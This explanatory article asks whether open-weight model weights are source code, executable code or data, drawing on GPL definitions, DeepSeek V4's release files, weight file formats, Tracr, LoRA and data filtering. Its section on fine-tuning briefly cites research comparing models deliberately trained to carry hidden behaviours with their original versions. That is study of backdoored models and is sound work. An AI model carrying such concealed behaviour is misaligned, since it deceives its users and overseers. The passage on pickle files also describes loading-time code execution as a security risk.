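# Open-weight AI models: source code, executable code or both

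## What an open-weight release contains, and what source code and executable code are

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer lets anyone download its weights. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's output for a given input. Large language models have billions or trillions of them. People who have the weights can run the model on their own computers, study it and adapt it, as Stanford HAI notes in *What is an Open-Weight Model?*

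Developers often describe open-weight models as open source. In ordinary software, that phrase refers to source code, the text that programmers write and edit, as opposed to executable code, which a computer carries out. Weights are a long list of numbers that nobody writes and that are not obviously instructions for a computer, so people disagree about whether they are source code, executable code, both or neither. This matters in practice because many software licences and legal rules depend on the distinction.

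### Source code, compilers and interpreters

A processor carries out only very simple instructions, such as copying a value, adding two values, or jumping to another instruction if the result is zero, and it reads them as binary numbers. Programmers almost always write in languages such as C or Python instead, using words, symbols and names of their own choosing, and this text is the source code. A program called a compiler translates the source code into machine instructions and stores them in a new file, the object code. The translation usually drops the programmer's comments and many of the names, so someone who has only the object code can run the program but will struggle to understand how it works. Valimaki (2005) writes that before open source became popular, users typically got programs only as object code. They could run these programs but needed the source code to fix or extend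 them.

An interpreter instead reads the source text and performs the corresponding actions immediately, without producing a file of machine instructions. People usually run Python scripts this way. Many systems combine the two methods by compiling the text into an intermediate code and then interpreting that code. Executable code therefore includes any instructions that a computer can carry out, directly or through an interpreter, so a Python script is both source code and executable code.

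A 2006 message to a Debian mailing list, *"object code" in the GPL and printed copies*, quotes the US Copyright Office's manual of practice, which defines source code as program code "as the programmer writes it" and object code as the machine-language version "which the computer executes". The Office regarded them as "two representations of the same computer program", so a registration covers the program rather than just one version of it.

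### The preferred form for modification

Open-source organisations needed a stricter test, because a company could delete the comments from its code and replace every name with a meaningless string, and the result would be hard to read but still text in a programming language. The second point of the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) requires source code to be "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". It bars deliberately obfuscated code and intermediate forms, such as the output of a translator. The Initiative's reason is that programs evolve only when people modify them, so modification has to be easy.

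The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* (GPLv3) lets people share and change a program as long as they pass on the same freedoms. It defines source code in nearly the same way, as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it", and object code as "any non-source form of a work".

That second definition does not mention computers or execution, and the Software Freedom Conservancy interprets it broadly in its guide to the licence, as covering every form of the work except the preferred one. If an author writes a manual in a word processor and exports it as a PDF, the PDF is object code in this sense, though nobody would call it a program. Under the GPL, any form of a licensed work is therefore either source or object code, even if it is only data.

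Anyone who passes on object code under the GPL must also make the "Corresponding Source" available. The Free Software Foundation's *GPLv3 Final Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007) sets out the wording, which the published licence kept. Corresponding Source is all the source code needed to generate, install and run the object code and to modify the work, including the scripts that control those steps. It excludes general-purpose tools, such as an ordinary compiler. For a work that is already in source form, the Corresponding Source is the work itself. This last rule is trivial for ordinary programs, but it matters for weights because, if they count as source form, they are their own Corresponding Source.

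### From data to a working model

Building a language model starts with data, since no programmer writes out the model's behaviour line by line. For DeepSeek V4, released on 24 April 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek gathered public text from the internet and obtained more datasets under agreements with other firms, according to its technical documentation (DeepSeek, 2026). Data-processing code then cleans such text and splits it into tokens, short pieces that each have a number, because the model can only do arithmetic.

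The next component is the training code, which defines the architecture, meaning the layers of the model and the calculations that connect them, and gives the weights starting values, usually random ones. It then runs a loop that feeds in some text, has the model predict the next token, measures the error with a formula called the loss function, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After very many repetitions, the predictions are good. The developers choose the data, the architecture and the settings of the loop, but not the values of the weights.

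Developers then train the model further to make it useful. DeepSeek's researchers wrote or assembled question-and-answer pairs for this phase, a small portion of which may have been based on what users had typed. According to NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a page for users of its hosted copy, DeepSeek first trained separate experts for individual domains and then combined them into one model through distillation, which means training a model to reproduce the output of others.

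Training produces a set of numbers, called weights, and inference code uses them to run the model. The code loads the weights, takes in a user's text as tokens and performs the calculations that the architecture prescribes, without adjusting the weights. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, point out that this code need not be the developer's own. Other programmers or a language model can easily write a version.

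Training loosely resembles compiling, in that people prepare an input and an automated process turns it into a file that people cannot read. But a compiler translates behaviour that somebody has already specified, whereas training code does not specify what the finished model will reply. Compiling is also cheap and repeatable. In 2023, Seger and colleagues put the computing cost of one training run for a leading model at $10–100 million.

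### The files in one release

DeepSeek V4 comes in two sizes. Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while Flash has 285 billion and uses 13 billion. Both are on Hugging Face, a website where developers host models. Hugging Face's *Duplicate from deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Pro*, a copy of the Pro repository, shows many of the files with their lengths, and DeepSeek's own pages provide most of the rest.

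| Part of the release | Files | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Numbered files in the safetensors format | The numbers that training produced |
| Configuration | config.json (67 lines), generation_config.json (9 lines) | Dimensions of the architecture; default settings for producing text |
| Tokenizer | Loaded from the same repository | Turns text into numbered tokens and back |
| Message encoding | encoding_dsv4.py (744 lines), with test cases | Arranges a chat as one input string and parses the reply |
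| Inference code | model.py (827 lines), kernel.py (536), convert.py (168), generate.py (155) | Loads the weights and computes the output |
| Licence | LICENSE (21 lines) | The MIT licence, for weights and code alike |
| Model card | README.md (240 lines) | Describes the model, its test results and its use |
| Paper | DeepSeek_V4.pdf | Describes the model at greater length |

Weights make up nearly all of the release by size. The whole inference folder for Pro is 76.3 kB in DeepSeek's file listing. The weights of the smaller model, Flash, fill 46 files in DeepSeek's repository, most of them about 3.6 GB, or roughly 160 GB in total. These files hold named arrays of numbers. The Hugging Face user ycui7 took 1,575 of these arrays from the last file and republished them separately in *DeepSeek V4 Flash MTP*, so that people could attach that piece of the model to a later version.

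The Python files are source code by every test so far. People wrote them and can read them, and anyone who wants to change how the model loads or formats a chat would edit them. An interpreter runs them as written.

DeepSeek's repository omits the material from the earlier stages. Its three folders cover images, message encoding and inference. It has no training data, training loop or code for collecting and cleaning the text. The documentation categorizes the data as public or licensed but does not list the datasets. The repository also leaves out the separate domain-expert models that DeepSeek consolidated into the final model. A recipient can therefore run DeepSeek V4 and train it further, but cannot repeat the process that made it.

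### A model with one weight

A program far smaller than DeepSeek V4 shows how code and weights divide the work. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is 0 or 1, and a single adjustable number, b:

```
output = 1 if x1 + x2 + b > 0 else 0
```

This is about the simplest form of an artificial neuron, the unit neural networks are built from. The table gives its output for two values of b.

| x1 | x2 | x1 + x2 | Output if b = −1.5 | Output if b = −0.5 |
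|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With the same line of code, the program computes AND when b = −1.5 (the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1) and OR when b = −0.5 (the output is 1 if at least one input is 1).

The code still matters, because it limits the program to four behaviours, and b only selects among them. Any b above −2 and up to −1 gives AND, and any b above −1 and up to 0 gives OR. Above 0 the output is always 1, and at −2 or below it is always 0. No value of b makes the program compute "exactly one of the two", because a larger sum can never change the output from 1 to 0.

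The same example can show training. Suppose b is −0.5, so the program computes OR, and someone wants it to compute AND. The training rule is to subtract 1 from b whenever the output is 1 and should be 0, and to add 1 in the opposite case. The training data are the four rows of the AND table. The first row gives the right output. The second row gives 1 where AND requires 0, so b drops to −1.5. The remaining rows are then correct, and all four are correct on a second pass. This is a small example of fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model that changes its weights but not its inference code. Someone who receives the resulting model gets the line of code and the number −1.5, but not the training rule or the four rows.

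The example is misleading in one respect, because anyone can see what b does and could have typed −1.5 by hand. Neither the developer nor the user can do that with 1.6 trillion numbers.

DeepSeek has since provided a full-size version of the same experiment. It released a successor, V4.1 Flash, on 9 September 2026 and updated it on 17 October. According to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide for users of the vLLM inference software, only the weights changed. The architecture, configuration file, tokenizer and message encoding stayed the same, and the same command runs either version. DeepSeek reports that the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 31.2 to 42.3, and the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, rose from 36.8 to 42.6 without tools. Users of an ordinary program would assume that an improvement this large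 came from rewritten code.

### Four answers for weights

People who disagree about whether weights are source code, executable code or both mostly agree on these facts but apply different tests: whether a person can read the weights, whether a person would change them in that form, and what a machine does with them.

**Weights are source code.** This answer relies on the test of modification. People who adapt an open-weight model usually train the existing weights further instead of starting again from the data. Francesco Poli's *What is source code?*, an essay on the GPL's definition, has an argument that supports this answer, although Poli does not discuss AI. Poli argues that the preferred form for modification is the one preferred by whoever last modified the work. For a digital photograph, Poli says the source is the picture itself, in the format that suits editing. The people and objects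 in front of the camera are not the source, because they are what someone would need to re-create the picture from scratch. By the same reasoning, a model's weights would be its source and its training data would not, because the data is what someone would need to re-create the model from scratch.

In its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* about its 2024 definition of Open Source AI, the Open Source Initiative includes parameters in the preferred form for modifying an AI system and says that training data "does not equate to a software source code". But the preferred form also includes the software that created the dataset, the software that trained the system and all the training data that the developer can legally share. On this account, weights are one part of the source, and a release of weights alone is incomplete.

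Poli also supplies the best objection. If being able to change a file made it source code, every file would be source code, since anyone can alter even a compiled program byte by byte with a hex editor. The dispute therefore depends on whether fine-tuning is more like editing text or patching a binary. The answer may depend on the change, since a developer can fine-tune a model to change its tone but has to go back to the training code to change its architecture.

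Whether weights are executable code depends on whether the inference code treats them as instructions to follow or as numbers to multiply. Weights share some features with object code: an automated process produces them, people cannot read them, and the running system's behaviour depends on them. Seger and colleagues write that trained weights on their own enable someone to do "nothing". They become useful only together with the architecture. This objection is weaker than it looks, because a Python script also does nothing without an interpreter.

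The GPL's term "object code" causes confusion here. Someone can consider weights object code in the GPL's sense, because they are not the preferred form for modification, without believing that any computer executes them.

Weights count as both source code and executable code only if they pass the tests of modification and execution separately. Scripts and hand-written web pages show that one file can be both the form people edit and the form people use, and Poli sees no difficulty in such cases. Weights seem to fit, since a DeepSeek user loads the same file that a fine-tuner starts from. But Poli calls the form people use the "final form", which means only that the work is ready for its end user. A photograph can be in final form too, though nobody executes it, so being in final form is not enough to make weights executable code. Under the GPL, weights could not be both source code and object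 code in any case, because the two categories are mutually exclusive.

**Weights are neither source code nor executable code, because they are data.** Seger and colleagues take roughly this position. They write that an AI system's "source code" can mean the inference code, the training code or both, and that weights and training data are further components that a developer can share or withhold independently. This position distinguishes instructions from the numbers they operate on. In the one-neuron program, the line is code and b is data.

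This matches how engineers store the files, but it is less clear that it reflects a deeper difference. A program gives the same output whether the programmer types −1.5 into the line itself or has the program read it from a separate file, yet the number is part of the source code in the first case and data in the second. The readability test weighs against calling weights source code, as the Copyright Office described source code, but it doesn't help in choosing between "executable" and "neither".

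### What depends on the answer

For example, suppose a developer publishes weights under the GPL, and a second company fine-tunes them and distributes the result. If weights are source code, the Corresponding Source is the weights themselves, and the second company doesn't have to give its users anything more. If weights are object code, it must also supply the source they came from, which would mean the training code and perhaps the training data. The second company may never have had the first developer's training code or data, in which case it could not comply.

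DeepSeek V4 is released under the MIT licence, which allows people to use, change and redistribute what they receive without having to provide source. Recipients may therefore pass the model on whether its weights count as source code, executable code or both. It remains uncertain whether weights have any copyright for a licence to cover. The Open Source Initiative takes no position on that and asks only for an explicit assurance, with the parameters, that they are freely available to all.

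Legislators and regulators frame the question differently. Some rules are more lenient towards published or open-source software, and a developer who releases only weights needs to know whether this leniency applies to software in general, only to source code, or to the model itself. Liability for harm can also depend on whether a file counts as a working product or only as information.

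## Whether a weight file is executed when a model runs

A computer needs both instructions and weights to run an open-weight model, and in most releases these come from different files. GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a convenient example because Hugging Face uses it to document the safetensors format.

### From a weight file to one token

To run GPT-2, a user typically writes a few lines of Python that call Transformers, Hugging Face's library of model code. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, loading a model requires a model class, which is the code for one architecture, and a function that fetches the stored weights and configuration. The GPT-2 class is part of the library, so it is on the user's computer before any weights are downloaded.

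The function then opens the weight file, whose format Hugging Face's *Metadata Parsing* describes. The first eight bytes give the length of a header, which is structured text that lists the name, number type, shape and position of every array in the file. For example, the array h.10.ln_1.weight has 768 numbers of 32 bits each, which take up 3,072 bytes, from byte 223,154,176 to byte 223,157,248 of the data after the header. The library makes all of the roughly 137 million numbers in the file available in memory under the names of their arrays, and does not try to execute any of them as instructions.

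Next, the tokenizer turns the user's text into token numbers, and the code uses each one to look up a row in a table of weights. Stacked together, the rows form a matrix x, which passes through a series of layers. GPT-2 is a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and its layers are of two main kinds. In attention layers, each token draws on information from other tokens. The other kind, called MLP layers, processes each token separately. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, give the formulas, which are roughly these:

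```
A = softmax( (x·W_Q)(x·W_K)ᵀ / √d_k )
attention output = A·x·W_V·W_O
MLP output = σ(x·W_1)·W_2
```

Every W is a matrix of weights from the file. The rest comes from the code and the configuration. d_k is a fixed size, softmax turns scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and σ is a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A real attention layer runs the first two lines several times in parallel and combines the results. The code adds each layer's output to x and moves on to the next layer. After the last layer, the code multiplies x by a final matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, uses the scores to pick a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

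A processor breaks each of these matrix multiplications into a very large number of small steps:

```
load an entry of x
load a weight
multiply them and add the product to a running total
```

The instructions for these steps are machine code from a library such as PyTorch, which its developers compiled before the user downloaded GPT-2. The weight is an operand, a value that an instruction works on. If the entry of x is 2 and the weight is 0.5, the total rises by 1. If fine-tuning changes the weight to −3, the total falls by 6, but the processor carries out the same instructions in the same order. Changing a byte of the compiled library, by contrast, could replace the multiplication with another operation or crash the program.

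In some models, weights can affect which other weights the processor loads. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, selected using scores that the code computes from a small group of routing weights. But the code still compares the scores and follows one of the routes that its programmers wrote.

### Which file formats carry instructions

Hugging Face developed safetensors to share weights in a format that could not execute code, as it explains in *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). The format contains only a header and the raw numbers. It is now the default on Hugging Face's site.

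GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers, stores more than weights in a single file. Its specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, requires the file to name the model's architecture, such as "llama", but the program that loads the file has to supply the architecture's calculations. The specification mentions a possible extension that would add a computation graph, a list of all the operations needed to run the model. A program could then run a model whose architecture it does not already support.

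GGUF files can contain a few instructions as well as weights. An optional field holds the chat template, which formats a conversation as one input string. The software company NobodyWho explains in *whats in a gguf* that this template is a script in a language called Jinja. An interpreter runs the script, which processes text and does not use the weights.

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a pickle file as a sequence of opcodes, or coded instructions, that a small virtual machine inside Python carries out to rebuild the saved object. Some opcodes can call almost any Python function, so a malicious file can do harm as soon as someone loads it. Python's developers strengthened their documentation's warning about this with *Warn more strongly and clearly about pickle security* (2019). In March 2025, about 44.9% of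 the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads still contained pickle models.

A pickled weight file is therefore literally executable, but its instructions normally run during loading, when they rebuild the arrays. The ordinary inference code then runs the model. PyTorch has a restricted loader that permits only a short list of functions. Kellas and colleagues tested whether this loader would be enough for 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models, and it was enough for every model in all but 219 of them.

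The same weights can also be converted from one format to another. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that 95.7% of safetensors adoptions were automated conversions of existing PyTorch files, and that 98.7% of repositories that used the conversion tool kept the old files. Many repositories therefore offer the same weights in both a PyTorch file, which contains instructions, and a safetensors file, which does not. Whether a weight file contains instructions depends on its format rather than on the weights themselves.

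Other releases include instructions in separate files. A configuration file was enough to describe early neural networks, which used standard layers, but a model with a new kind of attention needs code that specifies how to apply its weights. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) point out that every user would have to rewrite this code if it weren't included. They analysed around 45,000 repositories with custom code on five model-sharing sites. One of their examples is an earlier DeepSeek model, R1, whose repository includes a Python file that can run on the user's computer if the user switches on the trust_remote_code option.

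Mozilla's *Introducing llamafile* (2023) presents llamafile as a way to turn weights "into executables". The tool can take a 4 GB GGUF file and produce a program that runs on six operating systems without installation. The resulting file is executable, but it contains both the weights and a copy of llama.cpp, an ordinary inference program, which reads the weights as operands just as it would from a separate file. A video game's program file can similarly contain pictures without those pictures being code.

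### Weights as machine code for a neural network

The evidence so far favours calling weights data. Many people find this unsatisfying, because models of the same design differ almost entirely in their weights. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2024) argues that a neural network's training data is its source code, because it is how people program the model. A reader called tfb replied that the weights are machine code, because they are numbers that cause a suitable machine, in this case the neural network, to execute a certain program. The inference code then corresponds to microcode, the low-level layer with which some processors implement their own instructions.

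The best-known version of this idea is *Software 2.0* (2017), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which calls hand-written programs Software 1.0. In Software 2.0, the source code is usually a dataset that defines the desired behaviour and an architecture that provides a rough skeleton. Training "compiles the dataset into the binary", which is the finished network. When the network fails in some rare case, developers add labelled examples of that case to the dataset instead of writing code to fix it.

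Karpathy's software shows the appeal of this view. The programmer Simon Willison noted in 2022 that minGPT, Karpathy's code for training and running a GPT model, is only a few hundred lines long. Code that short determines very little of the model's behaviour.

A participant in *Training data access*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, writes that a trained model "is not binary code" and isn't even analogous to it. The computer's operations are exactly defined whether or not anyone knows the training data. The data does little to explain the model's decisions, whereas source code describes a program in full detail.

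This is a good argument against describing the data as source code, but it doesn't show that weights aren't executable, because an executable file need not have separate source code. In the discussion under pabs's *Back to basics* (2025), a comment on the Linux news site LWN, a reader called Wol gives the example of someone who creates an executable by typing its bytes into an editor, and that file would run like any other.

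The more direct reply to the machine-code argument is that the weights are data because a program reads them. But an interpreter also reads bytecode, the intermediate code of Python and many other languages. While a Python program runs, the processor executes the interpreter's machine code, which only reads the bytecode from memory. By the reply's test, then, no script would count as executable code. Another of Schneier's readers, Keller, compared open weights to "open bytecode".

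A better test is whether the value of each item determines which operation the reading program performs. In a pickle file, one opcode makes the program create the value False, and another makes it call a function. The value of a weight does not change the operation, because the inference code multiplies by it whether it is 0.5 or −3.

A machine with only one operation doesn't need opcodes either, and computer scientists have designed such machines. In one design, every instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different place if the result is zero or less, so a program is just a list of memory addresses. Those addresses still determine which numbers the machine subtracts and where it goes next, which weights don't do (apart from the limited effect of routing weights).

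A typical neural network consists mostly of two operations, matrix multiplication and replacing negative numbers with zero, and every pass through it takes the same amount of computation. A large C++ program, by contrast, can follow many different paths. Karpathy's essay lists the network's regularity as an advantage. That regularity is also why weights don't look much like instructions, although Karpathy doesn't draw this conclusion.

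A file is executable in the strict sense if it contains instructions that a processor or an interpreter carries out. If it determines what the running system does but the instructions come from somewhere else, it is executable only in a functional sense. Weights are executable in this functional sense. Changing a single number switched the one-neuron program between AND and OR, and the numbers in a large model have a far greater effect.

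The functional sense has no clear boundary, however. A payroll program also gives different answers if someone replaces its table of tax rates, but few people would call the table a program. The difference seems to be one of degree, because the payroll code already specifies how to calculate the tax, while inference code specifies almost nothing about how to answer a question. Whether the weights count as a program also depends on which layer of the system one is describing. According to Bytepawn's *Karpathy*, a summary of a later talk, Karpathy now also describes language models as a new kind of computer, with the prompt as its source code. The weights would then be part of the computer rather than the program.

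### Weights that do have source code

Lindner and colleagues built a compiler, Tracr, that produces weights from a program that a person wrote. The programs are in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond roughly to the layers of a transformer. This one calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
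```

The first line marks each token with 1 if it is an x and 0 if it isn't. The second selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the marks over the selected positions. For the input x, a, c, x, the results are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2.

Tracr first builds a graph of these operations and works out which values each can take. It then translates them one by one. The first line becomes an MLP layer, and the other two together become an attention layer. Tracr arranges the layers in order and expresses the model in an intermediate language called Craft, in which every dimension still has a label. It then converts the Craft model into plain weight matrices. Lindner and colleagues compare RASP, Craft and the weights to source code, assembly language and machine code. The weights run on a standard transformer implementation with layer normalisation removed.

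These weights have source code in the ordinary sense. To compute the fraction of a's instead of x's, a programmer would change one letter in the first line and recompile the program. The three lines are therefore the preferred form for modification, and by that test they are the source code and the matrices are object code.

A developer could store the matrices Tracr produces in a safetensors file like GPT-2's, and a processor would multiply by them in the same way. The format of a weight file and the way it runs therefore don't show whether it has source code, which depends on how the file was produced. Even compiled weights aren't executable in the strict sense, since they are operands of instructions that come from outside the file.

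Tracr is a research tool for small, well-defined tasks. RASP cannot express the probabilities a language model uses to choose its next token, and Lindner and colleagues expect that nobody will ever compile a full language model this way.

### How training differs from compiling

No human wrote the program that a trained model carries out, and training can quickly depart even from a program that a human wrote. Lindner and colleagues compiled a RASP program that sorts numbers, froze the resulting model's weights, and trained one additional matrix to compress its internal signals into fewer dimensions. The training penalised wrong answers and any difference from the original model's layer outputs. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the similarity of its layer outputs to the original's stayed around 0.8, where 1 would be a perfect match. The original used a separate dimension for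 each position to which a number might move, while the compressed model seemed to encode the position as the size of a single value.

This was a tiny model under tight constraints. Ordinary training leaves far more freedom because it rewards good outputs without prescribing how to produce them. Karpathy's essay also describes training as a search through possible programs for one that works, which fits better than the comparison with a compiler.

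Training also rarely produces the same numbers twice. The random starting weights and the order of the training data usually differ from run to run. Even if developers fix both, rounding can cause differences. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics processors split large sums among many units and may add the partial results in a different order each time. Each training step starts from the previous step's weights, so tiny differences can grow. Developers can often force a fixed order on identical hardware and software, but this usually slows training.

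Models with different weights can compute the same function. In the MLP formula above, swapping the first two columns of W_1 and the first two rows of W_2 leaves the output unchanged, because the same products are added in a different order. Even a layer with only four columns in W_1 has 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 equivalent arrangements. Two training runs could therefore learn the same function and still produce files that differ almost everywhere.

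Two training runs on the same data can produce models that answer a question differently without either being faulty. If two builds of the same source code gave different answers to the same input, that would normally point to a bug. This is a more serious problem for the compiling analogy than the differences in the weights themselves, because compilers don't always produce identical files either. Some of them record the time in the file they produce.

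The Open Source Initiative's definition requires a developer to describe the training data well enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system", as its executive director, Stefano Maffulli, quoted in a comment on Schneier's post. Even if a developer publishes all the data and training code, others usually can't check, number by number, that the released weights came from that data and code.

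### Which files are executable

| Component | Executable in the strict sense? | Role when the model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in safetensors | No | Operands; executable in the functional sense |
| Weights in GGUF | No, except for a chat template if there is one | Operands; executable in the functional sense |
| Weights in a pickle file | Yes, during loading | Operands once loaded; executable in the functional sense |
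| Configuration file | No | Sets dimensions and options for the code |
| Inference code, including custom model code | Yes | Supplies the instructions |
| llamafile | Yes | Supplies the instructions and contains the weights |
| Training code | Yes | None; it runs earlier |
| Training data | No | None; it affects the output only through the weights |

A developer who publishes only safetensors files and a configuration file has distributed no executable code in the strict sense. Someone who publishes the same weights as a llamafile has distributed an executable program, although the model gives the same answers. A rule that applies only to executable files would therefore cover the second release but not the first, and a developer could change whether the rule applies by using a conversion tool.

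## What can be read, changed and rebuilt from released weights

A safetensors file contains no instructions, but it could still be source code, because the GPL and the Open Source Definition define source code by how people modify a work, not by whether a computer executes it. Their phrase "preferred form for modification" is too general to test directly. Programmers prefer source code because they can change any part of the program, read the code to find where a change belongs, and rebuild the program. This suggests asking what people can change with only the weights, what they can read in them, and what they can do only if they also have the data and code to rebuild all or part of the model.

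### Fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning starts from the released weights and runs the same kind of loop as the original training, but on examples of the desired behaviour, such as a few thousand questions with good answers. The model already handles language, so it needs only small corrections. The developer doesn't need the original training code, since general-purpose libraries supply a training loop for most popular architectures.

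Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and takes a lot of memory. For each weight, the usual method also stores the latest correction and two running averages based on the corrections. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs room for about 28 billion numbers.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. It leaves the original matrix W alone and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product it adds to W:

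```
W' = W + A·B
```

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, A has 16 columns and B has 16 rows. The number 16 is the rank, which the developer chooses.

```
Full fine-tuning:  4,096 × 4,096               = 16,777,216 numbers
LoRA with rank 16: 4,096 × 16  +  16 × 4,096   =    131,072 numbers
```

LoRA trains 1/128 as many numbers, or less than 0.8%. The price is that it cannot make every possible change to W. If A is the single column (1, 2, 0) and B is the single row (0.5, 0, −1), their product is

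```
0.5   0   −1
1     0   −2
0     0    0
```

Six numbers determine all nine entries of the change, and every row is a multiple of B. Full fine-tuning could set all nine independently. With rank 16, every row of the change is a weighted sum of the same 16 rows. Rank 16 is usually enough to teach a model a style, a format or a narrow task, and in those cases LoRA does about as well as full fine-tuning. It tends to fall behind when the model has much more to learn, such as a new language from billions of tokens.

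The developer can add A·B to W and publish an ordinary weight file, or publish only A and B. The second option resembles a software patch, since the file is small and useless without the original weights.

Poli objected to calling every changeable file source code because anyone can alter a compiled program with a hex editor. Fine-tuning is a much better way to make changes, since it requires only examples of the desired result, not knowledge of which bytes to change.

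Some evidence suggests, however, that fine-tuning mostly redirects what a model can already do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), of the AI company Anthropic, compared models that researchers had trained to have hidden behaviours with their original versions, neuron by neuron. A neuron here is one unit of an MLP layer. It multiplies the layer's input by one column of W_1 to get a single number, its activation, then multiplies one row of W_2 by that activation and adds the result to the output. Many recent models have a third matrix that can also switch the neuron on or off. Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning had reused functions that the neurons acquired in pretraining, the long first phase on general text.

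### Editing a single fact

Model editing tries to change one stored fact by calculating new weights directly. It treats a matrix in an MLP layer as a kind of lookup table. A vector k that represents "the Eiffel Tower" goes in, and a vector that helps to produce "Paris" comes out. To make the model answer "Rome", the editor works out a vector v that would produce this answer and changes the matrix so that k gives v. The simplest such change is

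```
W' = W + kᵀ·(v − k·W) / (k·kᵀ)
```

Multiplying k by the new matrix gives exactly v. But the same matrix also processes every other input. For another vector q, the output moves by

```
(q·kᵀ) / (k·kᵀ)  ×  (v − k·W)
```

If k is (1, 0) and q is (0.6, 0.8), the fraction is 0.6, so q receives 60% of the change meant for the Eiffel Tower. Only a vector that doesn't overlap with k, such as (0, 1), receives none of it. Practical methods adjust the formula with statistics about typical inputs so that common inputs are affected less, but the vectors for related subjects tend to overlap, so an edit to one subject can still affect others.

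Edits also fail to update related facts. A model edited to output that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome may still generate directions to it by the Paris metro. If someone makes many edits to the same model, the unwanted changes add up and can eventually damage its general performance.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), also by Shone and Dunlap, gives an example of why facts are hard to isolate. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, one neuron adds the token "John" for two unrelated facts: the name of the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who changed this neuron to correct one fact could disturb the other. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. By contrast, a programmer would change a fact in a program's table of landmarks and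 cities by editing one entry.

### Changes that start from the data

A company might want a model that contains no information about its competitors. It could fine-tune a released model to avoid the subject, or remove text about the competitors from the training data and train a new model. An experiment with a different subject compared the two approaches.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) set out to train a model that lacked certain knowledge of dual-use biology (research with both beneficial and harmful applications) and would still lack it after other people fine-tuned it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They left the data unfiltered for one model and filtered it for the others using a list of specialist terms. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms,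 which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training. A milder version did the same in the main phase, but in the final phase a small classifier checked the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

The filtered models scored no better than chance on questions about the topic that didn't list the possible answers, and they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. The team then fine-tuned them on text about the missing topic in two full fine-tuning runs and two LoRA runs, for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, and the models largely resisted relearning it. Methods that alter the finished weights stopped preventing relearning after less than a tenth as much fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap found that most such "unlearning" methods they tested appear to hide knowledge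 instead of removing it.

Fine-tuning was still of some use for this purpose. Before anyone fine-tuned the models further, the best methods that worked on finished weights suppressed the topic about as well as filtering did, and slightly better on multiple-choice questions. That might be enough for a developer who controls how people use a model. Filtering the data mattered for a developer who wanted the model to lack the knowledge, not merely to behave as if it did. Even the filtered models could still answer questions about the topic when the prompt included a passage with the answer.

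*Deep Ignorance* also reports a result that fits poorly with the view that training data is source code. The team wrote documents containing false information about the topic and mixed them into the final phase of training, expecting this to strengthen the filter's effect, but it made no convincing difference. Fine-tuning on these documents often raised the filtered models' scores, possibly because they drew the models' attention to biology in a way that helped them guess the answers. A programmer can usually work out what a changed line of source code will do, but people who change training data have to train the model and measure the result.

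### What researchers can read in the weights

Someone who has the weights and the inference code can observe everything the model calculates. They can record every activation, switch off any neuron and see how the output changes. It is harder to work out what the numbers mean, which is the aim of interpretability research.

Until recently, individual neurons looked almost impossible to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated the interpretability of neurons in a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about what it represented. A common explanation was superposition, in which a network with fewer neurons than concepts represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second model to separate the concepts and studied that model instead of the neurons.

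Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, helped to establish the older view, but his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that it was largely a mistake. A famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape found in both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a Newsroom America summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

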